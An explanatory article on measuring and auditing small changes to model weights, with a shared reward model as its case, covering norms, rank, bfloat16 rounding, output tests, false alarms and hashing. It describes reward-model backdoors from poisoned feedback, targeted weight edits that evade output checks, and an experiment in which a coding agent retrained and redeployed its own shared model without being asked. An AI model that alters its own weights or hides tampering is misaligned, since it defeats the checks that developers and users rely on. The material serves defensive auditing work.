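# Would a small change to a model's weights be detected? Measuring and auditing changes, with a shared reward model as the test case

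## Reward models, their weights and what detection means

The weights of a neural network are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the network computes. Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, takes up 15.26 gigabytes according to *RollArt* (2025), a description of a large training system. That is roughly two bytes per weight. Two models can differ in a few weights, or by a tiny amount in every weight, and still give the same answers to everyday questions. A weight perturbation is the difference between altered weights and the original ones, whatever its cause. A targeted change is a perturbation that alters behaviour on a narrow set of inputs and leaves behaviour on other inputs almost unchanged.

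A reward model gives a response a numerical score, and developers use these scores to train another model, the policy, to write responses that score highly. People talk to the policy and seldom look at the scores, so a fault in the reward model can go unnoticed until the policy has learned from it.

### From pairs of responses to a score

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Normally a final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, engineers add a small linear layer called the scalar head, which multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and sums the products into a single score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes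 this as the usual design.

The training data consist of pairs: someone has compared two responses to the same prompt and marked the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the scores of responses A and B with the probability that a person prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 would give the same 73%, because only the gap enters the formula, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score from the same model. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice, which in this example is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose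 B.

The reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of reasoning models, is a language model with 72 billion weights and a linear head, trained for one pass over 82,000 pairs. Some newer reward models have no linear head. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is a language model that writes out its reasoning about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score. A check on such a model has to allow for variation in both the written reasoning and the scores.

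### From scores to a policy, and why runs share a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes the high-scoring responses more likely. For a prompt x and a response y, the usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

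The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to that point.

*Nemotron-Cascade* dropped that term. It sampled eight responses to each prompt, subtracted the group's average score from each score and divided by the group's standard deviation. A perturbation that added 5 to every score would therefore leave the policy's training unchanged, while one that added 0.1 to only some of the eight scores would change it. The effect depends on which responses gain. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could predict much of an edited reward model's effect on a policy from the score differences alone.

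Several training runs often share one reward model, mostly because of cost. *Nemotron-Cascade* used one 72-billion-weight reward model to train policies of 8 and 14 billion weights, and used it again in a later instruction-following stage. Serving a reward model is also expensive. In one run, *RollArt* reserved four GPUs for scoring and measured an average utilisation of 7.4%. Since a reward model's weights stay fixed while the policy trains, *RollArt* moved the scoring to a separate service that can shrink to nothing between steps. *PlexRL* (2026) argues on economic grounds for managing a whole cluster at once, so that one job can use capacity that another leaves idle.

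When a reward model runs as a service, a training job that uses it may never load the model's weights. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes reward models that run as registered services, which training jobs find and call by an identifier. Such a job relies on the identifier to reach the right weights, so somebody could load different weights behind it without changing the job's own code or settings.

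Different organisations also share reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, took its rewards from the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B instead of building its own. Wang and colleagues used two models from the same Skywork series as the standard for judging other reward models. An altered file at a common source could therefore reach both one group's training run and another group's evaluations.

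### How weights come to differ from what people believe they are

Anyone who relies on a model assumes something about its weights, for instance that they are the ones the developer published in March. Such assumptions can be wrong for several reasons, most of them innocent.

The most obvious cause of a weight change is an announced update. Teams add penalties to their reward models, retrain them on cleaner data or combine several into one. A full training run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, so, according to Wang and colleagues, teams evaluate most such edits on short runs or not at all. Everybody knows that the weights changed, but perhaps not what else changed besides the intended part. Another routine cause is conversion to lower precision. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory and rounds almost every number in the file, and operators often do this without changing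 the model's name.

Hardware faults are harder to detect. Silent data corruption occurs when a processor returns a wrong result without raising an error. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Google estimated this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. The researchers trained identical models on fifteen machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for this fault and on a healthy machine paired with each. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, stayed similar within each pair while the weights drifted apart. On a few machines, the loss spiked during fine-tuning, and some of these spikes ruined the weights entirely. The size of the first error predicts the damage poorly. *TrainSDC* (2026), a study with artificially injected faults, found that some large deviations fade as training proceeds, while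 others bias later updates and persist.

A host can also serve different weights from the ones it advertises, to save money or because an intruder replaced them. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's public models, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Users who had recorded a hash (a short value that changes if any bit of a file changes) of their files before the break-in could check their own copies for tampering without relying on the company's investigation.

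That leaves unauthorised edits by an outsider, an insider or an AI agent. There is now an experimental example of the last. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, the AI security company Irregular told a coding agent that an application was giving users wrong answers and asked for a fix, without mentioning training. The application and the agent ran on the same weights, and the agent had access to those weights, the training tools and the deployment path. It traced the errors to the model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version to every program that shared it. In further tests, retrained models reproduced sensitive information that they had absorbed, and one lost a refusal behaviour it had learned. Irregular had arranged the conditions that made this possible, so the experiment does not show how often it happens elsewhere. Agents proposed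 retraining less often when there was an obvious fix in the application itself. Irregular recommends that operators decide in advance whether an agent may modify the model, and that they evaluate and approve the result before release.

### Integrity as a security goal

Information security separates the confidentiality of data from its integrity. For a model, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot obtain the weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines a model's integrity as the absence of secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne's general definition, that data remain authentic and uncorrupted, also covers hardware faults. Copying a weight file without permission breaches confidentiality but not integrity. A public reward model's weights are not confidential, and its users need its integrity all the more.

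Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, and they list misaligned AI agents as a third threat. They worry less about direct edits to the weights than about manipulated training data, because such edits are comparatively easy to spot. Deleted weights show up as zeros, and random noise raises the loss above the values that developers logged with earlier checkpoints. This argument is convincing for crude damage but much less so for a targeted change, which barely alters the average loss. On Ma and colleagues' machines, weights moved a long way without the loss revealing it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints and checksums to guard against the replacement of a whole model. These also cover small edits, since a checksum detects a change regardless of what it does.

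### Three questions that people confuse

Disputes about altered models often shift between three questions: whether the bytes are the same, whether the behaviour is the same, and whether any difference is harmful. Each question needs its own evidence. A hash comparison shows whether the bytes are the same. Comparing behaviour means comparing outputs on particular inputs. Harm depends on what people want the model for, and no measurement can establish it alone.

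Changed weights, changed behaviour and a fault do not always occur together. Converting a model to 8 bits changes most of the bytes and may change little else. Identical weights can also behave differently. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues overwrote the faulty machine's weights with the healthy machine's after every training step, and the corrections that the two machines then computed still differed, by up to 5% of their size on the worst machine. Sound hardware has a milder version of this problem, called run-to-run noise, in which the outputs of unchanged weights vary with the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests into batches. A difference in behaviour may also be intended, as when a team retrains a reward model to stop favouring long answers.

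The most troubling case is a reward model that behaves well on the test and badly elsewhere. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied reward models with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Manipulated examples made up between 0.5% and 10% of the training data. Even at 10%, the models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary test pairs. When the trigger was present, manipulating 0.5% of the data was enough to cut their accuracy at recognising the safer response from 75% to 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A hash of the finished file would not have revealed the backdoor, because training itself produced that file. Catching this kind of tampering requires either records of where the training data came from or searches for tampering that don't need a clean copy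 of the model.

### False alarms and power

Run-to-run noise can make a test on outputs report a change when there is none. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability of this, and its power is the probability that it reports a change when there is one.

Suppose a team has saved a response that the original reward model scores at 2.00 on average. With unchanged weights, repeated scores are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 0.02. The team raises an alarm whenever a new score differs from 2.00 by more than 0.04, so unchanged weights trigger a false alarm in about 4.6% of checks. If the weights are altered so that the response averages 2.04, the alarm is raised half the time. Widening the margin to 0.06 lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.3%, but it also lowers the power, the chance of detecting this change, to 16%.

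Averaging more scores avoids this trade-off. The average of 16 scores has a standard deviation of 0.005, so a margin of 0.015 keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.3% and catches the same alteration almost every time. This calculation assumes that the 16 scores vary independently. If the server batches them identically each time, it may repeat the same error in all 16. The remedy is to spread the scoring across different hours and batches.

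A daily check with a 4.6% false alarm rate produces a false alarm about every three weeks on a model that nobody has changed. If one check in a thousand coincides with a real change, a thousand checks will produce about 45 false alarms and have a 50% chance of producing a true one. Staff who have investigated forty false alarms may not examine the next alarm carefully.

Sometimes engineers can remove the noise. Ma and colleagues used a compiler that fixed the order of every operation, so all their healthy machines produced results identical to the last bit. Any mismatch therefore meant a fault, and the false-alarm rate was effectively zero. Comparing the outputs of individual parts of the network still missed three of the fifteen faulty machines, a power of 80% for this group. Comparing whole training steps detected all three, though one only barely.

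### What a claim of detection has to state

The question "Would it be detected?" is too underspecified to answer. Suppose several teams share a reward model as a service, and somebody has altered it so that responses recommending one product score slightly higher. Whether a team detects the change depends on five things: its reference copy, its access to the model, the test it runs, the test's false-alarm rate and when it checks. A reference copy is a copy of the weights, or a record of their hash, that the team trusts to be the original. White-box access means the team can read the weights, and black-box access means it can only send inputs and see outputs.

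| What to state | The team finds the change if | The team misses it if | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | it recorded the hash when it approved the model | it recorded the hash after the alteration | Record the hash at approval and store it away from the server |
| Access | it can read the weights that the server has loaded | it sees only scores and has no earlier ones to compare | Save scores from the approved model, or run a trusted copy alongside |
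| Test | its saved responses include some that recommend the product | none of them do | Draw test inputs from the prompts that the training runs really use |
| False-alarm rate | it averages enough scores to have high power at the rate it can tolerate | it sets a strict threshold and scores each response once | Repeat the measurement and average |
| Moment | it checks during the run as well as before | it checks at the start and the alteration comes later | Repeat the check on a schedule and log the results |

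In this sense, a change is imperceptible only relative to a specified test, false-alarm rate and amount of resources. A team with black-box access and a hundred saved responses may miss the alteration in the example, while a colleague who can hash the file may detect it within minutes.

The time of the check is the easiest of the five to forget. In the cloud service that Ma and colleagues studied, operators could test a machine only when no customer was using it. Some of the fifteen machines were healthy at first but began to fail the tests after a period of training work. A months-long run can therefore start on sound hardware and finish on faulty hardware with no scheduled test in between, unless the people running it pause periodically to recompute a known result.

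## Measuring the size of a change

Someone with both the original and altered weights can subtract one set from the other and summarize the difference in a few numbers. Someone who sees only the outputs can instead compare the two models' scores or probabilities on the same inputs. The two measurements often don't match, because a large difference in the weights may leave every output unchanged and a tiny one may reverse a preference.

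### Measures taken on the weights

Write $w$ for the original weights, $w'$ for the altered ones and $\delta = w' - w$ for the weight perturbation, which has one entry per weight. Four measures are common:

- The number of weights changed is the count of entries in $\delta$ that are not zero.
- The largest single change, or L∞ norm, is the biggest entry, ignoring its sign.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. It is the straight-line distance between the two models when every weight is a coordinate.
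- The relative norm is $\|\delta\|_2 / \|w\|_2$, usually given as a percentage.

Take a model with 8 billion weights, each about 0.02 in size, and three invented perturbations.

| Perturbation | Weights changed | Largest single change | L2 norm | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight moves by 0.000001 | 8 billion | 0.000001 | 0.089 | 0.005% |
| One weight moves by 0.089 | 1 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.005% |
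| 4,096 weights of a scalar head move by 0.00016 each | 4,096 | 0.00016 | 0.010 | 0.0006% |

Neither the count of changed weights nor the largest change measures both how many weights moved and how far. The L2 norm combines the two in one number, so it cannot separate the first perturbation from the second. The relative norm depends on the denominator. The third perturbation's norm is 0.0006% of the whole model's but 0.8% of the scalar head's. A whole-model figure can therefore make a change in one small layer look negligible, and reporting the relative norm for each matrix prevents this.

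*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured how much the weights differed within thirteen pairs of released models. Turning a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions changed the weights by 1% to 13% in relative norm. Two later training stages of the open model OLMo 2 changed its weights by less than half a percent.

Measuring a distance also requires the right starting point. Altaf found that one published version of OLMo 2 does not descend from the main release of its own base model. He compared the two sets of weights using the cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine was 0.00, while related pairs of this kind scored at least 0.99. Anyone who used the main release as the reference would have measured the distance between two unrelated models. Computing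 the cosine first catches this mistake, and recording the exact revision of the reference prevents it.

A large distance doesn't prove that behaviour has changed, either. Attention layers, which let a language model combine information from different tokens, contain pairs of matrices that act one after the other. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rotated one matrix of such a pair and cancelled the rotation in the other, so the layer computed the same function as before. With a random rotation, the norm of the change to each matrix is about 1.4 times the norm of the matrix itself. Showing that such a change is harmless requires comparing outputs.

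### The rank of the difference

The weights of a layer form a matrix, and so does the difference between the weights before and after a change. The rank of that difference is the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows. If the rank is 1, every row is a multiple of the same pattern. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original weights, which caps the rank of the difference at a small number such as 8.

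It is tempting to read a low rank as the mark of a targeted change and a high one as the mark of a diffuse change. Strict rank is a poor guide, though, because rounding the altered weights adds tiny differences in every direction and can push the rank of almost any saved update close to the maximum. Researchers instead work with the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which are the strengths of the independent patterns. One measure counts those above 1% of the largest. Another, the stable rank, is

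$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Suppose the difference has one pattern of strength 10 and a hundred of strength 1. The count is 101 and the stable rank is 2, and both are correct.

Altaf found the same pattern in a real update, made by fine-tuning a model with half a billion weights on instructions. The count was 97% of the maximum, close to the 99.6% for random noise, but the stable rank was 10% of the maximum, against 44% for noise. A report that an update is "nearly full rank" therefore means little without the same figure for a random matrix of the same shape.

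Neither the norm nor the stable rank of an update shows what the model learned from it, so one has to test the model on inputs to find out. Altaf also ran preference training twice, once with the real labels and once with the labels swapped on a random half of the pairs. The two updates had the same norm and almost the same stable rank, but on new pairs the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is chance.

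### How the idea of an imperceptible change reached weights

In research on image classifiers, an adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels that is too small for a person to see but makes the classifier err. Researchers usually keep it small by limiting how much any one pixel may change, which is a limit on the perturbation's L∞ norm. Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) applied the term to weights in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* They limited how much any one weight could change and asked whether a model within that limit could contain a backdoor.

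A small change to a model's weights can install a backdoor. In six experiments with small text classifiers, in which no weight changed by more than 0.01, the backdoor worked on 92% to 100% of inputs that contained the trigger. The relative norm of the change was between 0.5% and 2.4%. With a limit of 0.001, the backdoor worked little better than chance. At the 0.01 limit, accuracy on ordinary inputs ranged from 4.2 points below the original model's to slightly above it, so a labelled test set would have raised suspicion about only some of the models. Comparing hashes with the original files would have shown that all six had been changed.

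The analogy between pixels and weights is weaker than the shared name suggests. A limit on pixel changes approximates what people can see, but nobody looks at weights, and a program that compares two files detects a single changed bit. Garg and colleagues had a stronger second reason for the limit. Converting a model to lower precision also changes every weight slightly, so an auditor might dismiss a deliberate edit as rounding. The auditor can check by converting the trusted original with the same procedure and comparing the result bit for bit with the model under audit. Ordinary rounding always gives the same result, so any difference has another cause.

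### What rounding removes

Developers usually release weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. For a weight whose size lies between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, neighbouring bfloat16 values are $2^{e-7}$ apart. Zhu and colleagues calculate that this gap is 0.39% to 0.78% of the weight, so large weights have wider gaps than small ones.

Near 0.02 the spacing is $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012. The closest available value to 0.02 is 0.0200195, and the next one up is 0.0201416. If somebody adds 0.00005 to a weight of 0.0200195, the sum is still closest to the old value, so saving the file restores that value exactly. If that was the only edit, the file's hash is the same as before. Adding 0.00007 puts the sum past the midpoint, so the saved weight is 0.0201416 and the stored change is 0.00012, about 1.7 times the size of the edit.

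Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, gives the general rule that rounding always erases a change smaller than 1/512 of the weight and erases some changes up to 1/256. Of the three invented perturbations above, the first, which touched 8 billion weights, would disappear entirely on saving, while the other two would survive.

Training software gets around this limit by keeping a second "master" copy of the weights in a 32-bit format. Tiny updates accumulate there, and the bfloat16 copy changes only when they push a weight past the midpoint between two adjacent bfloat16 values. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning runs it examined, the bfloat16 copy used to generate text lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master. On some tasks, the master scored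 12 to 50 points lower than the bfloat16 copy made from it.

An auditor should ask which file a measurement refers to. A small edit to the master copy may not show up in the current bfloat16 file but may appear in a later one, once further training has moved the same weights past a rounding midpoint. Recording a hash for each file lets the auditor detect a change in either one.

### How many weights ordinary training changes

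A count of changed weights is hard to interpret without knowing how many weights normal training changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) drew attention to how reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights unchanged. It treated two bfloat16 values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues object that this tolerance is too large for very small weights. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, even though the difference is about 134 times the spacing between bfloat16 values near 0.000001.

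They used a test equivalent to comparing the stored bits and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% unchanged. These figures cover whole training runs. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights keep their bfloat16 value over a single step of reinforcement learning, in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but rounding hid most of the resulting updates.

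In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed the role of the number format by measuring the same kind of update in four formats on a model with 30 billion weights.

| Number format | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 99.46% |
| 16-bit with a finer grid (FP16) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.07% |

*Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) also reports a gap between the two 16-bit formats. The first four updates to a smaller model changed 9.21% of its weights in FP16 and 1.16% in bfloat16.

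A file in which only half a percent of the weights differ from the reference may simply be one training step further on. The pattern of the changes can help show whether it is. In the runs that Hu and colleagues measured, about 95% of the model's weight matrices contained at least one changed weight. Spot checks on a few matrices would reveal an update like that but could easily miss an edit to a single matrix, which is a reason to hash every matrix.

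Exact matches also help identify a model's origin. Singh compared forty fine-tuned robot-control models with their common base. In the median model, 22% of the sampled weights were still bit-for-bit identical to the base's, compared with 0.1% for a model trained from scratch. A high share of exact matches is good evidence that one file descends from another, even when their hashes differ.

### How far fine-tuning moves a model

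The number of weights that changed doesn't measure how far they moved. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on ordinary chat data, using one example per step and a low learning rate of one millionth. They measured the L2 distance from the original weights after full fine-tuning, which can update every weight, and after rank-8 LoRA.

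| Steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

One step of full fine-tuning moved the model about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA. LoRA needed 256 steps to move it roughly as far as full fine-tuning did in one. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of directions in which LoRA can move the weights.

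These distances are very small relative to the precision of bfloat16. Moving a single weight near 0.02 to the next bfloat16 value produces an L2 distance of 0.00012, nine times that of the whole first step. Taken at face value, these distances mean that the first step of full fine-tuning changed only weights much smaller than 0.02.

Chauvin and colleagues use L2 distance as a proxy for how hard a change is to detect, and in their experiments LoRA was indeed the harder of the two to detect. The proxy is reasonable when the models differ mainly in how long they trained on similar data. It becomes unreliable when a person or a fault can change the direction in which the weights move as well as how far they move.

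### Measures taken on the outputs

A team that uses a reward model as a service may never see $\delta$, but it can save a set of prompts and responses, score them with the approved model, and score them again later. The mean score shift is the average absolute difference between the old and new scores, and the maximum score shift is the largest. If ten of a thousand saved responses gain 0.5 and the other scores don't change, the mean shift is 0.005, which run-to-run noise can easily hide. The maximum shift is 0.5, which is much easier to notice. But the maximum depends on one response, and it tends to grow with the number of responses scored even when the weights haven't changed, so the team has to set the alarm threshold by repeatedly scoring a set of the same size with the approved model.

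Both figures can also overstate a change, because only score gaps matter when comparing responses within a prompt. *Poolwise* (2026), which examines how to evaluate reward models across prompts, shows that shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount leaves their ranking, the accuracy on preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average shift before measuring removes this harmless part. A team that compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every response below a fixed score, should also keep the raw shift, because it affects those comparisons.

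A third measure is the share of preference pairs whose order flips. It is close to what people care about, but it depends only on the sign of the score gap. If the gap between two responses shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1, the modelled preference falls from 73% to 52%, but the order doesn't flip. If the gap moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the pair counts as flipped even though the preference barely changes. Reporting the changes in the gaps alongside the flips distinguishes these cases.

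A model's answers can flip without changing its accuracy. If an altered model gets five pairs wrong that it used to get right, and five right that it used to get wrong, ten pairs have flipped but its accuracy is the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed language models, distinguishes measures of capability, such as accuracy, from measures of distance from the original model, such as flips. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has changed needs a measure of distance.

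For models that produce probabilities, the usual distance is the KL divergence. If the original assigns probability $P(t)$ to a token and the altered model assigns $Q(t)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

and one averages the result over many positions in many texts. It applies directly to reward models that write out their reasoning. A reward model with a scalar head has no token probabilities, but its Bradley-Terry preference probabilities serve as well. If a gap grows from 1.0 to 1.1, the preference rises from 73% to 75% and the divergence is about 0.001.

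For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the perturbation $\delta$. Zhu and colleagues write it as $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} F \delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to the weights. If the gap had grown by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the divergence would have been about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller. A tiny divergence can therefore correspond to a modest shift.

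The divergence is an average, so it can hide a large change on rare inputs, and it does not show which answers became more likely. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) relates the divergence to flips through a power law. In the same paper, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, roughly equals the share of flipped decisions. Both relations come from studying compression, which disturbs a model broadly, so there is little reason to expect them to hold for a targeted change. Computing flips separately for each type of prompt is safer than inferring them from an average.

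### Why a small norm can have a large effect

The gradient of a score, $\nabla_w r$, lists for each weight how fast the score rises as that weight increases. For a small perturbation, the shift in the score is approximately the dot product of the two lists:

$$r(w+\delta) - r(w) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla_w r = \|\delta\|_2 \, \|\nabla_w r\|_2 \cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. The norm of the perturbation is only one of three factors, and the angle can matter far more.

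For a scalar head, the effect of a weight change on the score can be calculated exactly, because the score is a weighted sum and its gradient with respect to the weights is the hidden state. Suppose the head has 4,096 inputs, each about 1 in size, so that the hidden state has a norm of $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. A perturbation with a norm of 0.01 in a random direction raises the score through some weights and lowers it through others. These effects mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.01. If a perturbation of the same norm moves every weight in the direction that raises the score, the shift is 0.01 × 64 = 0.64. A score difference of that size would turn an even choice between two responses into a 65% preference.

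This perturbation, the third in the first table, has the smallest norm. It changes each weight by only 0.00016, but rounding does not remove the effect. If the head's weights are near 0.02, saving them in bfloat16 reduces each change to 0.00012 and the shift to 0.5.

Such a change can favour one response over another only by a limited amount, because hidden states tend to resemble each other. A perturbation aligned with one hidden state also raises the scores of similar responses, and the shared increase cancels in the difference between scores. If the hidden states of two responses have a cosine similarity of 0.9, a perturbation with the same norm of 0.01 can change the gap between their scores by at most about 0.29. That is still far more than random noise of the same norm would usually produce.

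In a whole network, the ratio between the effect of moving in the best-aligned direction and that of moving in a typical random one grows with the square root of the number of weights, as long as the approximation holds. Experiments also show a large difference. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each in random directions and in the most damaging direction they could find, at equal norm. Benchmark scores stayed almost constant up to some distance along random directions and then collapsed, but along the most damaging direction they had already collapsed at the smallest distance tried. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, found that reversing the signs of two critical weights cut an image classifier's accuracy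 by 99.8%, while reversing up to 100,000 random signs did not consistently lower accuracy in many classifiers.

A beneficial change can be just as small. Gao and Gao gave a model one step of reinforcement learning with a learning rate of one millionth. In 32-bit precision, its accuracy on 64 logic puzzles rose from 17% to 84%. The copy rounded to bfloat16 was still at 19% after three steps.

Random noise can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. When Altaf added noise with the same norm as a model's real post-training update, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the model with the real update scored 64.5%. Altaf's model had only 0.6 billion weights, and Chen and colleagues found that larger models tolerate more noise without harm.

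Most abilities survive targeted changes. Chen and colleagues also moved the weights in the direction of a short fine-tuning run on harmful examples. The safety score dropped quickly, while scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming held up about as well as they did under random noise. Someone who tested only those three abilities would have missed the change.

Before relying on a check, a team can test it on altered models, which are easiest to make by adding random noise to the weights. Noise moves nearly every score a little, including the scores of whichever responses the team has saved, so a check on those responses can look very sensitive. A targeted change of the same norm may move the scores of one kind of response a great deal and those of the saved responses hardly at all. In the scalar head, the scores of a hundred saved responses depend on at most a hundred independent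 directions out of 4,096.

A team that measures a check's power on noise will therefore probably overstate its power against targeted changes. Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to test such checks. It includes fine-tuned and pruned models as well as noisy ones, but none with a targeted change. A fairer trial would add models with narrow, known changes and report the power for each kind separately. The team can also draw fresh responses for each check. If it can read the weights, it can compare hashes, which detects changes equally well in every direction.

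## Checking the files: hashes and signatures

A team that can read a model's files can check them for changes without running the model. It computes the hash of each file and compares it with the hash of the original. The comparison needs no test inputs or alarm threshold, but the team must know the original's hash. A digital signature lets the team confirm that this hash came from the model's publisher, even when the download passes through servers the team has no reason to trust.

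### Why one bit is enough

The usual hash function for model files is SHA-256, which turns a file of any practical size into 256 bits. It pads the file, adds a record of its length and cuts the result into blocks of 512 bits. It also keeps a running state of eight 32-bit numbers, which start at fixed values. For each block, 64 rounds of additions, rotations and logical operations mix the block's bits with the state, and the algorithm adds the outcome to the previous state:

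$$H_i = H_{i-1} + c(H_{i-1}, M_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is the block, $c$ stands for the 64 rounds and $H_i$ is the new state. The state after the last block is the hash. Each state feeds into the next, so every bit of the file influences the hash.

The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit when stored as text. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba5fb0a30e, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db32271fe25. On average, a one-bit edit changes half of the hash's 256 bits, and so does replacing the entire file.

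A hash comparison therefore detects any change to the saved weights, however small. Moving one weight out of 8 billion to the next bfloat16 value produces as clear a mismatch as retraining the model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Comparing the altered file's hash with the original's would reveal that change. The check misses only edits that rounding removes when the model is saved, and those leave the file unchanged.

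Identical files always have identical hashes, so the false-alarm rate is zero. If an accident alters a file, the chance that its hash stays the same is about 1 in $2^{256}$, or 1 in $10^{77}$. Someone who tampers on purpose can try many versions of an edit, but without a shortcut, matching the hash of an existing file takes around $2^{256}$ attempts. Producing two new files that share a hash takes only about $2^{128}$ attempts, which matters if the same person submits one file for approval and delivers the other. Even that would take a billion machines, each trying a trillion files per second, about 11 billion years. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a proposal for signed records that follow a model from its training data to its outputs, Sharif (2026) judges this margin sufficient for current threats.

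A hash mismatch doesn't show how much changed or why. An announced update also causes a mismatch, and the team then has to review the new version on its merits. Even a file with the same weights can fail the comparison. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied a conversion program that sometimes writes a local file path into the model's metadata, which changes the hash of the whole file. They avoided the problem by separately hashing each tensor (an array of weights, such as one layer's matrix), which also shows which layers changed. Sharif combines the layer hashes in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. A verifier can use that value to check the whole model or a single layer.

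Checking a random sample of the file saves time but gives up the guarantee. If $m$ of a model's $N$ blocks contain an edit and the team checks $k$ blocks, the chance of finding the edit, as Liu and Tsai state it, is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

Dividing 8 billion weights into blocks of 256 gives 31 million blocks. An edit to a scalar head with 4,096 weights affects 16 blocks. Checking a random 1% of the blocks finds the edit 15% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 17% of the file. If the edit affects only one block, a 95% chance requires checking 95% of the file. Hashing the whole file is usually practical. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the 15.26 gigabytes of Qwen3-8B takes about 15 seconds. Much larger collections take longer, which is why *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating models and datasets, concentrates on the hash computation.

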